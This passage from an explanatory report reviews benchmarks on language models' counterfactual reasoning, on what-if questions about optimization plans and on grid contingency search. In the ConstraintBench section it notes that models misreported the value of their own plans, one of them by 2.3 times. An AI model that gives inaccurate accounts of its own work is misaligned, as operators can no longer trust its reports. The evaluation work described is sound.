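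Models differed widely on the eight directional questions where the true finding is counter-intuitive. GPT-5.2 scored 94.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 43.2 percent, while random guessing would score 33 percent. But across all four models and five prompts, accuracy was about the same on counter-intuitive questions (69 percent) as on obvious ones (68.2 percent). Step-by-step reasoning helped more on obvious questions, adding 26.7 points, compared with 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones.

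The paper calls intuitiveness the dominant factor because most of the variation in accuracy was between cases. That doesn't follow, since cases also differ in many other ways. The paper also attributes wrong answers to intuition because, when the right answer was "increase", 72 percent of the wrong ones were "decrease". But the models may have misread the questions, which ask what would have happened *without* the policy. A model that knew the finding but overlooked the "without" would make the same mistake. This explanation would also fit the trouble models had with negation in CounterLogic.

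Two other results matter more for operators. When the prompt mentioned that some analysts thought the policy had no effect, accuracy on the directional questions fell from 72 to 34.2 percent, close to chance. An operator who asks, "Losing this pump wouldn't matter much, would it?" could run into the same problem. Asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on counter-intuitive questions only from 69 to 71.9 percent, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake.

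High scores on this test also call for some caution, because the 40 studies are well known and their results are probably in the training data. GPT-5.2 may have reproduced many of the answers from that data, which it couldn't do for a reservoir rule that nobody has tried.

### Where the errors enter

A wrong final answer doesn't show which part of the reasoning failed. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, split the task into four stages: identifying the relevant variables, drawing the causal links between them, finding the variable that the question changes, and working out the result. At each stage, they gave the model the correct results of the earlier stages, so that one mistake couldn't cause the next.

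Their example is a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78. Would tutoring have helped? Tutoring is the exposure (x), family income is a background condition (z), and study time is a mediator, a variable through which the exposure affects the outcome. The calculation has two parts:

m' = f(x', z), then y' = g(x', m', z).

The model first calculates the new study time m' from the changed exposure x', then uses m' to calculate the new score y'. In the example, tutoring raises study time to nine hours and the score to 85. Someone who left study time at five hours would underestimate the effect.

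Yang and colleagues tested models on about 48,000 items from 11 datasets of text, images, mathematics and code. They scored most stages with F1, which falls when a model leaves out correct answers or adds wrong ones. Models drew the links well, with most scores above 90 out of 100, and were generally good at finding the changed variable. They did worse at identifying the variables, especially mediators that the text only implied. On the three text-only datasets, GPT-5 scored 5 to 7 points lower for mediators than for exposures. Models also had trouble working out the final outcome. GPT-5's scores for this ranged from 88 on simple text questions to 69 on a coding dataset, and Llama 4 Scout scored as low as 39.

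The high scores for drawing links are weak evidence that a model could draw a causal diagram of an unfamiliar water plant, because the links follow a standard pattern once somebody has labelled the exposure, mediator and outcome. Some of the errors with mediators are also debatable. When a marathon runner collapses, for example, the expected mediator is dehydration, and "overexertion" is marked wrong.

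Missing a mediator can still be dangerous. In the earlier heat-wave example, a model that considered only the rise in demand would wrongly conclude that the city had enough power, even with correct arithmetic. It would miss the warm river, which limits unit A and leaves the city 5 MW short.

### Open questions without a single right answer

Operators sometimes ask open-ended questions, such as how a long drought would affect a region, and several answers could be reasonable. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench to test answers to this kind of question. They collected its 220 questions from websites such as *xkcd What If* and *AlternateHistory* and rewrote them. About half concern science and technology, and most of the rest concern history and society.

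GPT-5.4 scores the answers because there is no answer key. It breaks each answer into claims and graphs them, with arrows showing which claim leads to which. The process score is the share of causal arrows that the answer clearly supports. A separate rubric score, based on criteria written for each question, measures whether the answer sticks to the premise, includes the main mechanisms, stays within the field's constraints and notes uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two.

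| Model | CounterBench (%) | WhatIfBench final | Process score | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 63.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 56.3 | 60.4 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.7 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 76.7 | 52.3 | 58.1 | 46.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.0 | 52.0 | 54.1 | 49.9 |

GPT-5.5 had the best final score, 64.62 out of 100, but this is not the percentage of questions it answered correctly. The process score measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, not whether they are true, and the judge is instructed not to accept a link on the basis of outside knowledge. For example, an answer might state that a heat wave warms the river and that the warmer water lets unit A produce more power. The second link is false, but it would count as supported because it is stated clearly, while a true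 link that is only implied would not. The rubric can catch some false claims, but only if the judge recognizes that they are false.

The scoring has other sources of error. When people checked the graphs, they judged between 89 and 92 percent of the arrows valid, so a model can lose points for links that GPT-5.4 extracted wrongly. The judge also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, the top scorer, and might favor it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5, the ranking stayed the same and final scores changed by 0.63 points on average and 1.57 at most, so favoritism is an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.5's lead. But two language models can make the same mistakes, so the comparison with people is more informative. The final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between human scorers.

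Wang and colleagues also sorted the faults in answers that scored below 60. The most common was a causal gap, where the answer jumps to a consequence without establishing what leads to it, which affected 49 percent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60 to 70 percent of the other models'. Premise drift, where the answer departs from the hypothetical premise, affected 14.5 percent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30 to 39 percent of the others'. For an operator, drift is probably the worse fault, because the model answers a different question.

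Success on formal questions didn't carry over reliably to open ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on CounterBench but fourth on WhatIfBench. CoIn raised GPT-4o's CounterBench score by more than 35 points, but raised GPT-5.5's WhatIfBench score by only 1.35. A checklist helps a model follow rules it already has, so it helps less with open questions, where the model has to supply the rules itself.

### Correcting a fact partway through

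During an incident, operators often learn that something they were told earlier was wrong, such as when a meter has frozen or a valve reported closed was open. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such corrections, using 474 computer games at five levels of difficulty. Each game hides something, such as a number or the shape of a network, and the model asks questions until it is ready to answer.

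In one variant, the game answers the model's second question wrongly and corrects the mistake on the next turn. In another, the researchers add irrelevant text to the rules and replies. The table gives the percentage of games each model solved.

| Model | Ordinary game | Irrelevant text added | One answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 70.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 42.8 | 36.7 |
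| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.7 | 40.3 | 36.0 |

The correction lowered every model's score more than the irrelevant text did, and the best-performing model lost the most, almost 17 points. The correction also lowered scores more than retelling the game as a realistic story, such as one about patients in a contact network. Starting a new game without clearing the old one from the conversation didn't lower scores, so conversation length alone doesn't explain the drop.

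In this variant, which Fan and colleagues call "counterfactual revision", the model only has to replace a false observation with a true one. That is closer to Pearl's abduction step, where new evidence changes what a reasoner should infer about hidden conditions, than to a counterfactual in his sense. Some failures may also be formatting errors rather than reasoning errors. Fan and colleagues counted 316 games in which Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the required format, and a correction in the middle of a game might make such errors more common.

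The researchers also gave models all the evidence in a game and asked which observations were unnecessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro discarded 83 percent of the observations on average. When it had to solve the games using only the rest, its success rate fell from 70.8 to 48.9 percent. An operator who asks a model to pick out the alarms that matter could miss one that the diagnosis depends on.

### How far this applies to engineering and newer models

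Scores go out of date quickly. Models went from near chance on CounterBench to around 80 percent in little more than a year, and developers have released stronger ones since Wang and colleagues ran their tests, so the 14-point gap that Joishy and colleagues found is a poor estimate for a current model. The kinds of error may last longer. GPT-5.5 still left causal gaps, and a correction still affected Gemini 3.1 Pro despite its better overall score.

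Engineering questions are easier than these tests in some respects. Physical laws are more stable than the behavior of voters or armies, and GPT-5.5's process score was 73 on science and technology questions and 57 on history and society questions. Engineers can also use written models of their equipment, which supply the causal information that records lack, according to the hierarchy theorem.

In other ways, real resource decisions are harder than these tests. Most of the tests accept a yes, a no or a direction of change, but a grid operator needs to know whether the city will be 5 MW or 50 MW short. The tests' causal graphs also have no loops, whereas in a real network, one line's failure shifts power onto others, which may then fail and shift it again. A model could do well on all these tests and still get such a calculation wrong.

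The results on conflicting premises probably matter most for edge cases, because ordinary experience is a poor guide to them. When an operator asks what would happen if a backup pump kept running after its normal power supply failed, a model might reason as if the pump had stopped, as it usually would.

A utility with a simulator can test whether a language model reasons from the premise it is given. It could take a set of equipment failures, ask the model about each one in neutral and in leading words, and then correct one of the facts halfway through. The simulator supplies the right answer each time, so engineers don't need another language model as the judge. If the model's answers change with the wording, or stay the same when a relevant fact changes, it isn't reasoning from the premise.

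## Can AI answer what-if questions about an allocation plan?

A planner who asks what would happen if demand rose by 20 MW, or if a warehouse closed for a week, wants to know how the best plan would change. Once somebody has written down the costs and limits, the question has a definite answer that a solver can look for. A language model can help by working out the new plan itself, or by translating the question into a change to the optimization model and leaving the calculation to the solver.

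A language model that answers a what-if question directly can break a constraint or get the arithmetic wrong. Having the model translate the question for a solver removes those errors, but if the translation is wrong, the solver will correctly solve a problem the planner didn't ask about.

### Shadow prices and where they stop

The quickest way to answer a what-if question is to extrapolate from the current plan. In the two-generator city, when demand is between 100 and 180 MW, the cheaper unit A is at its 100 MW limit, so each extra megawatt comes from unit B and adds $50 an hour to the bill. This $50 is the shadow price of demand, meaning the change in the lowest possible cost when demand changes by one unit. In this range, meeting a demand of d MW costs 50d − 3,000 dollars an hour, which is $4,500 at 150 MW and $6,000 at 180 MW.

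At 181 MW, the formula gives $6,050, but no feasible plan exists. Costs below 180 MW don't reveal this limit, so a model trained on thousands of plans from that range could predict every cost in it perfectly and still give a normal-looking cost for 181 MW. If the optimization model allows unserved demand at a penalty of, say, $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the shadow price jumps from $50 to $10,000 at the limit. A demand of 190 MW then costs $106,000 an hour, while extrapolation gives $6,500.

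Yes-or-no choices cause jumps in cost even where feasible plans exist. Suppose unit B can't run below 30 MW. At a demand of 100 MW, A supplies everything for $2,000. At 101 MW, B must start up at 30 MW and A drops to 71 MW, so one extra megawatt raises the cost to $2,920.

Deza and colleagues have a faster method for problems with such choices. It solves the original problem once, saves information from the solver's search, and uses it to calculate a lower bound on the cost after a change. When they changed a single number, the method calculated the bound in less than a millisecond, and the bound was typically within a small fraction of a percent of the true optimum. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 2,000 to 240,000 times as long to find an equally good bound.

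But a lower bound doesn't show that a plan exists. For the city, the simplest version of the method gives the same formula as before, 50d − 3,000. At 190 MW, the bound of $6,500 is valid but useless, because no feasible plan exists at any price. An operator could use such bounds to screen thousands of questions, but would still need a solver to confirm that a feasible plan exists for the important ones.

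### Answering without a solver

Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026), in *ConstraintBench*, tested how well language models solve planning problems on their own. They gave six models 200 problems, 20 from each of ten areas:

- order fulfillment
- production mix
- shift scheduling
- crew assignment
- job-shop scheduling
- project planning
- vehicle routing
- bin packing
- investment portfolios
- facility location

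Each prompt described the whole problem in words, including its costs and limits. A program checked every plan against every constraint and compared its value with Gurobi's proven optimum. A plan counted as optimal if it was feasible and within 0.1 percent of the optimum.

| Model | Feasible plans (%) | Optimal plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5 | 12.5 |
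| o4-mini | 50.5 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5 | 8.5 |

Even the best model broke at least one constraint in more than a third of the problems. Feasible plans were usually good, averaging between 89 and 96 percent of the optimal value. But feasibility matters more than optimality to an operator, who can afford a plan that costs 5 percent too much but can't get 110 MW from a 100 MW unit.

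The share of feasible plans varied greatly between areas. On average, 85 percent of the plans for facility location were feasible, but only one of the 120 crew assignments was, because the rules on hours, workloads and qualifications interact. The ranking of the models also changed between areas, with o4-mini producing the most feasible plans for order fulfillment and the fewest for shift scheduling. A hospital therefore can't judge a model's staff rosters by how well it plans order fulfillment.

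Some plans used containers that didn't exist, and others ignored delivery times or went over budget. The models also misreported the value of their own plans in 20 to 34 of the 200 problems. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro reported 2.3 times the true value. An operator therefore can't check a plan by asking the model how good it is.

Some failures had little to do with planning. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to return a readable plan 13 times, probably because it used up its output limit on reasoning. Developers have since released stronger models. A more lasting limitation is that every problem had a feasible plan, so the test doesn't show whether a model would notice an impossible request. Tso and colleagues don't recommend having a model answer directly in real operations, and they consider a solver more reliable for most uses.

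### How OptiGuide works

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes OptiGuide, which connects a language model to the solver that plans server deliveries for Microsoft's data centers. The solver chooses a supplier, date and location for each delivery, and planners review the results. Before OptiGuide, answering one what-if question took more than three operators and an on-call engineer.

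Li and colleagues illustrate the system with a coffee company that buys beans from three suppliers for two roasteries. A planner might ask what would happen if supplier 1 couldn't ship to roastery 2.

1. A component called the coder adds context to the question, including similar questions with the code that answers them.
2. The language model writes code for the change. Here it needs only one new constraint, which sets shipments from supplier 1 to roastery 2 to zero.
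3. A safeguard checks the code. If it finds an error, it either asks for a corrected version or tells the user that the request failed.
4. The solver finds the best plan for the changed problem.
5. The language model explains the result and compares it with the original plan.

In tests on five planning problems, GPT-4 reached 93 percent accuracy when the prompt included ten examples of the same type of question. Its accuracy was 59 percent with no examples and at most 84 percent with ten examples of other types. GPT-4 got credit for a question only if it answered every variation correctly. The drop on unfamiliar questions matters for edge cases because an unusual event is likely to prompt questions that the examples don't cover.

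Microsoft reports that OptiGuide cut the average time to answer planners' questions from 2.5 days to almost nothing. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy of the deployed version, which still used GPT-4, at around 90 percent. Microsoft began with the most common questions and planned to add others while monitoring accuracy. One wrong answer in ten may be tolerable for a planner with time to check a delivery date, but not for an operator with only minutes to respond to a failed power line.

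### When the solver gets the wrong question

Some errors come from ambiguity in the user's wording. Li and colleagues give the example of a planner who asks for a delivery "fifteen days earlier", which could mean 15 days before today, the planned date or the deadline. If the language model picks the wrong meaning, the solver returns an exact answer to the wrong question.

Li and colleagues also saw code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for example because it didn't match a name. Suppose a grid operator asks whether the city could cope if unit A were limited to 60 MW. The two units could then supply only 140 of the 150 MW needed. But if the code looks for "Unit A" and the data list it as "A1", the new limit may apply to nothing. The solver would then return the old $4,500 plan, and the language model would report that the limit makes no difference. This conclusion would be false-safe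 even though the solver worked correctly. The tool could guard against this by showing the operator which numbers changed and giving a warning if none did.

Two versions of the code can also give the same answers to ordinary questions but different answers to extreme ones. Li and colleagues accept either a constraint that sets shipments to zero or a shipping cost of 10 billion as a way to ban a shipping route. Both lead to the same plan as long as there is another route. But if an operator bans unit A when demand is 150 MW, the constraint makes the problem infeasible, while the huge price produces a plan in which A runs at 70 MW and the bill is about $700 billion an hour. A program that only checks whether the solver found a plan would accept this one, though a person would notice the bill.

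*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) distinguishes changes to a model's data from changes to its structure. A 20 percent rise in demand changes only the data. A new rule that no supplier may provide more than 40 percent of purchases changes the structure. The tool described in the paper builds optimization models from conversations with users and can save a model separately from its data. A user can then edit a number in a table and solve the problem again without new code from the language model, which leaves fewer chances for a translation error. Many contingencies require only a change to the data. For example, an operator can represent the loss of a generator by setting its capacity to zero.

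### Requests that no plan can meet

In *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognize impossible problems without a solver. Some problems involved fitting a network onto the limited connections of a quantum chip, and others involved coloring a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. The researchers also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on both kinds of problem, and about half of the training examples for each kind were impossible. The table gives the percentage of cases each model classified correctly.

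| Model | Chip, possible | Chip, impossible | Coloring, possible | Coloring, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.2 | 95.8 | 5.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 55.0 | 100 | 28.3 | 100 |
| Trained model, one try | 98.0 | 99.0 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| Trained model, eight tries | 100 | 99.8 | 95.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-5.2 did well on impossible coloring puzzles mainly because it labeled almost all coloring puzzles impossible. A grid operator who relied on such a model might cut off customers when a workable plan existed. The trained model was more balanced, but it labeled about 18 percent of the impossible coloring puzzles possible, which is the more dangerous error. Its accuracy on impossible cases fell to 75.6 percent on chip puzzles that differed from its training data.

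The figures above cover only the yes-or-no answer about whether a solution exists. With eight tries, the trained model produced a valid solution for 23.4 percent of the solvable chip puzzles and 6.8 percent of the solvable coloring puzzles. GPT-5.2 with reasoning did better, at 31.2 and 24.3 percent. An operator should ask for the plan itself and check it, because a model's answer that a plan exists is weak evidence that it can find one.

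Solvers can also fail to determine whether a plan is feasible. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the optimization model for the chip puzzles, then ran Gurobi for a minute. Gurobi proved only 17.2 percent of the impossible cases infeasible. If a solver runs out of time without an answer, the agent should report the case as unresolved.

A proof of infeasibility may mean that the request is impossible or that the optimization model was written incorrectly. Suppose the city can supply only 180 MW and the model sets demand at 190. If demand really is 190, no correct rewrite will help, but if the language model typed 190 instead of 150, the operator needs a rewrite. ORPilot treats both cases as errors and asks the language model to try again. Xie notes that this wastes time on problems that are truly impossible. Retrying could also do harm if the language model drops a real limit to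 get a plan.

Xie proposes a classifier to tell the two cases apart and an agent to explain the conflict, but has built neither. The explanation would use a standard solver feature that finds an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of constraints that can't all hold but could if any one of them were removed. For the city at 190 MW, this set contains the demand and the two capacity limits. From this, an operator can tell that the city needs either 10 MW more supply or 10 MW less demand.

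### Repairing a broken model

In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) tested whether language models can fix faulty optimization models. They added a known error to working supply-chain models to make 976 faulty ones, and used 284 as the test set. Most had become infeasible. A language model had up to 20 steps to restore feasibility and could query the solver to find which constraints conflicted. Five other checks tested whether the new plan made business sense, for example whether orders fluctuated sharply from one period to the next.

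GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of 22 general-purpose models, each repairing 42.2 percent of the problems, while the average was 21.3 percent. Two small models that Ao and colleagues trained for this task repaired 81.7 and 80.3 percent. General models mostly failed at the first stage, restoring feasibility in 27.6 percent of cases on average, compared with 97.2 percent for the trained models. They did best when the conflicting constraints directly identified the error. When the error was overstated demand at one stage of the chain, the conflict appeared elsewhere, and even the top general models fixed almost none of these cases.

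About one in four of the general models' feasible repairs failed the business checks. Ao and colleagues give the example of a repair that relaxes a capacity limit and lets one stage of the chain order ten times what it can handle. The one-in-four figure is somewhat misleading because three of the 22 models did badly for not following the required format. The other 19 still failed about 13 percent of the time, often enough that an operator shouldn't accept a repair just because the solver now finds a plan.

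The trained models' advantage may be smaller in practice. A program generated all the errors, and the trained models had seen the same ten types in training. Every test problem also had a known fix, so the results don't show whether a model would leave a problem unchanged when it is written correctly but has no solution.

### Catching a wrong model that still solves

When a solver reports that a model is infeasible, the user at least knows something is wrong. Xie tested ORPilot on three sets of benchmark problems and found that in most failures the solver instead found an optimum for the wrong model, so the user got no such warning. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ORPilot solved 75 of 100 industrial problems correctly. Xie also tried adding a second agent to check the solutions, but in early experiments it caused more problems than it solved. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also report that they lack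 adequate tools for validating a complete model written by AI.

Li and Hai (2026) propose a partial solution in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*. They change a model's inputs and check whether the results are consistent with what optimization theory guarantees. For example, relaxing a constraint can never worsen the optimum, because every plan that was allowed before is still allowed.

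Suppose a language model writes an optimization model with unit A's limit as a ≥ 100 instead of a ≤ 100. With demand at 150 MW, the faulty optimization model runs A at 150 MW, at a cost of $3,000. A tester then raises A's capacity from 100 to 160 MW. This should lower the correct cost from $4,500 to $3,000, but the faulty model now requires A to produce at least 160 MW when demand is only 150 MW, so the problem becomes infeasible. More capacity can't make a feasible problem infeasible, so the tester can tell the model is wrong without knowing the right answer.

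Other tests use the same idea:

- If the only costs come from meeting requirements, setting all the requirements to zero should bring the total cost to zero.
- Making an option extremely expensive should give the same result as removing it, provided the problem can be solved without it.
- Swapping all the data for two units that play the same role should leave the total cost unchanged.

A full check took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds on the short word problems Li and Hai used. Larger models would take longer.

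The tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models. An older method, which flags a model if cutting a capacity barely changes the result, flagged 54.9 percent of them, often because the capacity wasn't fully used. Li and Hai then added errors to the correct models. Their tests caught 56.1 percent of the core errors, such as reversed limits, missing constraints and dropped costs. Some errors can be caught only under certain conditions. The tests caught 70.0 percent of these when Li and Hai could confirm the conditions and 23.5 percent when they couldn't.

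Checking only the final cost against a known answer would have missed many of these errors, because almost a quarter of the faulty models in the main error classes still gave the correct cost for the original data. The tests caught 40.4 percent of those models.

These rates depend on having a trusted description of the correct model's structure, which most users lack. Without one, the detection rate across all tested error types fell from 44.5 to 29.2 percent, and the tests caught none of the missing constraints, because a tester can't change a limit that isn't in the model.

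The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that the tester knows what each number means. When a language model had to work this out from the text, the tests flagged 155 of 562 optimization models that had the right optimal value. About 23 percent of the flagged models had real defects, and the rest were false alarms caused by misread numbers. A more cautious version flagged only 13 of the 562, but it also caught fewer of the models with wrong values, 15.9 percent instead of 27.6 percent.

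### Errors that these tests can't find

Li and Hai also prove that their tests can't detect some errors. One such error, doubling every cost in a model, is harmless because the best plan stays the same. Another is an unnecessary constraint that has no effect in any case the tester tries but could still rule out a good plan in a rare, untested situation.

Errors in units of measurement are more worrying. Suppose a language model multiplies the limit it is given for unit B by ten, so that B can supply 800 MW instead of 80. At the usual demand of 150 MW, the cost is still $4,500. Raising B's limit doesn't increase the cost, and setting it to zero makes the problem infeasible, as in a correct model. Li and Hai prove that an error that multiplies a number by a constant passes every test in their set that changes only one number. But at a demand of 190 MW, the faulty optimization model returns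 a $6,500 plan in which B produces 90 MW, which the real unit can't do.

Swapping the data for A and B can expose the error. The cost stays at $4,500 in a correct model but drops to $3,000 in the faulty one, because the factor of ten now applies to the cheap unit's 100 MW limit. In the experiments, the tests detected 38.8 percent of such errors, almost all of them by swapping. Swapping works only when two units play the same role in the model.

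Language models can catch some of what the tests miss. Li and Hai asked DeepSeek-V4-flash to judge a set of faulty and correct models and took the majority of five answers. It caught 93.2 percent of the faulty models but rejected 11.7 percent of the correct ones. A failed test proves that a model is wrong if the tester has read the numbers correctly, but an engineer has to check the language model's verdict. It therefore makes sense to run the tests first and then use the language model to decide what else needs review.

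### Constraints nobody wrote down

All of these tests compare a model with its written description. If the description leaves out a real limit, a model that matches it will leave out the limit too and still pass. The solver could then return a plan that breaks the limit, because no constraint rules it out.

In the earlier heat-wave example, an operator might ask only what would happen if demand rose to 170 MW. The solver would return a $5,500 plan that doesn't show the 5 MW shortage, because nothing in the model links the warm river to unit A's capacity. The operator has to know about that connection and ask about both changes.

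When Microsoft replaced its spreadsheets with a solver, it ran into missing constraints. The planners knew many rules and goals that had never been written down, and the developers had to work with them to record these. ORPilot tries to do something similar by interviewing the user, one question at a time, before it builds a model. The interview can reveal assumptions that the user thought too obvious to mention, but not a dependency that neither the user nor the language model identifies.

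Planners' corrections can reveal more of these rules. At Microsoft, planners can override the solver's plan when it doesn't meet business needs. A utility could record the reason for each override and add a constraint whenever the model doesn't already account for that reason. This works best for limits that come up often, since planners may never have corrected a plan for a rare event.

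## Do AI agents find the equipment failures that endanger a power grid?

Besides asking what would happen if a particular unit failed, grid operators have to find out which of thousands of possible failures would do the most damage. Several research groups have tested whether language model agents can find these failures, and some have compared the agents with ordinary software.

### Removing a component and recalculating the flows

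Engineers use contingency analysis to look for dangerous failures. A program removes one component from a model of the grid, recalculates how power flows through the rest and compares the results with the operating limits. It then puts the component back and moves on to the next. A failure is dangerous if it overloads a line, pushes a voltage outside its limits or splits the grid into separate islands.

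Suppose three identical lines carry power from a plant to a city. Each carries 60 MW and has a limit of 100 MW. If one line fails, its 60 MW splits equally between the other two, which then carry 90 MW each, so the lines pass the N-1 test. If two fail, the last line must carry all 180 MW, 80 percent over its limit.

The effect of losing two lines isn't the sum of the effects of losing each one. Either failure alone adds 30 MW to the last line, which would suggest a total of 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 MW. But when the first line fails, half of its power moves to the second, and when the second fails, that power has to move again. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich (2012), in *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem*, give a formula that accounts for this. It uses L_zx, the share of line x's flow that moves to line z when x fails. If x and y both fail, the flow on z rises by:

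[L_zx(f_x + L_xy f_y) + L_zy(f_y + L_yx f_x)] / (1 − L_xy L_yx),

where f_x and f_y are the flows on x and y before the outage. In the example, every share is 0.5 and every flow is 60 MW. The formula gives (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90) / 0.75 = 120 MW of extra flow, for a total of 180 MW.

The formula uses the DC approximation, a simplified version of the power flow equations that leaves out voltage problems. A full AC calculation includes voltages but takes longer.

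### Why pairs of failures are hard to check

A grid with 46 lines has 46 possible single outages and 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich used the DC approximation to check all of the roughly 5.3 million pairs in a model of the Polish grid with 3,269 lines. They found 524 that cause an overload, not counting overloads that one of the two outages would cause by itself. That is about one pair in 10,000, so an operator who checked pairs at random would rarely find one of them.

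Their algorithm finds the dangerous pairs of failures much faster without AI. It calculates an upper limit on the overload each pair could cause and discards the pair if that limit is harmless. Two rounds of this left 6,128 pairs, including all 524 dangerous ones. Within the DC approximation, the method can't miss a pair that causes an overload.

Checking every pair with a more detailed physical model takes much more computing. Gràcia-Calvo, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks*, did this for a test grid with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They ran 57,122 scenarios, counting each pair in both orders, and 9.85 percent failed their security criteria. Each scenario took about 30 seconds, so running them one at a time would have taken about 20 days. Eight 48-core computers finished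 in five hours. Operators may need an answer in 15 minutes, and that would require about 160 such computers if speed rose in proportion to their number.

This approach cannot cover every triple outage on a large grid. *Generalized Contingency Analysis Based on Graph Theory and Line Outage Distribution Factor* (2020) uses a 2,000-bus test grid with 3,206 branches (lines and transformers), which has about 5.5 billion possible triples. Removing even seven lines at random seldom causes an overload on this grid, but a guided search easily found four lines whose loss does. Researchers now want to know whether a language model agent can guide such a search.

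### A search with only 80 checks

Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, built a test of this skill on a 39-bus grid with 46 branches. "SS" stands for steady state, meaning the condition of the grid once it has settled after a failure. The agent may check only 80 of the 1,035 pairs, and it has to report the 20 it considers worst. It can:

- rank all the pairs by how heavily loaded their branches are before the outage
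- rank them by a rough estimate of the stress after the outage
- run an exact DC calculation for a pair, which uses up one of the 80 checks
- change the output of generators to reduce overloads
- submit its report

A hidden evaluator calculates the effect of all 1,035 pairs. It scores each pair by how far it overloads the remaining branches, with a penalty if the grid splits. It also uses the log of the agent's checks, so an agent can't get full credit for a lucky guess.

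Mylonas and colleagues measure three kinds of recall, each as a share of the true worst 20 pairs. Submitted recall counts the pairs the agent reported, found recall counts those it checked, and evidence-backed recall counts those it both checked and reported. If an agent checks 10 of the worst 20, reports 8 of those and adds 3 correct guesses, its submitted recall is 55 percent, its found recall is 50 percent and its evidence-backed recall is 40 percent. The gap between the last two matters because an operator can't act on a danger that the agent found but didn't report.

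### How to read the false-safe rate

The benchmark also defines a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous pairs that the agent either did not check or did not report. Mylonas and colleagues count the most severe 5 percent of pairs as dangerous, which comes to 52. A report can list only 20 pairs, so even a perfect agent leaves out 32 and has a rate of 32/52, or about 62 percent. If the report could list 52 pairs, the same agent could reach zero within its limit of 80 checks.

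The rate therefore means little without the size of the report. An agent that leaves out 42 dangerous pairs has a rate of 81 percent, but 32 of those omissions were unavoidable because the report had no room for them. A utility that uses this measure should let the agent report every dangerous pair it finds, or at least publish the lowest possible rate next to the agent's.

The definition of "dangerous" also matters. If it always means the worst 5 percent of pairs, a very strong grid has 52 dangerous pairs even when none of them breaks an operating limit, and a weak grid may have hundreds that do but aren't counted. The benchmark can instead define danger by operating limits, which would be more useful to an operator.

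### A simple rule did better than GPT-5.5

Mylonas and colleagues ran each agent on eight versions of the grid with different demand and generation. The table shows the averages.

| Agent | Pairs checked | Found recall (%) | Evidence-backed recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: check the most heavily loaded branches | 80 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Rule: combine three rankings | 80 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
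| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Command-R-35B | 19 | 13.1 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 28 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Every agent had the ranking by load as a tool, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the winning rule by checking the first 80 pairs on that list. Its recall also varied widely between versions of the same grid, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Qwen3.5 got the same scores as a script that followed the other ranking, so it probably relied on that list. Either model could have tried a few pairs from each list, seen which list found worse outages, and used its remaining checks on that one.

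The two weakest models had trouble with the procedure itself. Command-R-35B found some severe pairs but submitted a report in only one of the eight cases. Mistral-Nemo-12B stopped after 28 checks on average.

The main results don't include false-safe rates, but the recall figures give a range for each. GPT-5.5's reports contained an average of 6 of the worst 20 pairs. The other 14 pairs it reported may or may not have been among the 52 dangerous ones, so its false-safe rate was between 62 and 88 percent. For the rule based on load, the range is 62 to 80 percent.

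GPT-5.5 did better at finding a single very bad outage. On average, the worst pair it checked was 96 percent as severe as the true worst pair, but random choice reached 93 percent, so this is weak evidence of skill.

None of the language model agents tried to fix anything, although they had a tool for adjusting generators. A scripted agent that used the tool reduced the average severity of the worst 20 outages by 7.7 percent, so the available fix was modest.

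These results come from one small grid and simplified physics, and developers have since released stronger models. The scoring also favors the winning rule, because losing heavily loaded branches tends to overload others, and the test doesn't count voltage problems. The limit of 80 checks is artificial, since the evaluator easily calculated all 1,035 pairs. It represents the limit that slower simulations impose in real studies.

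### Dangerous single outages that agents missed

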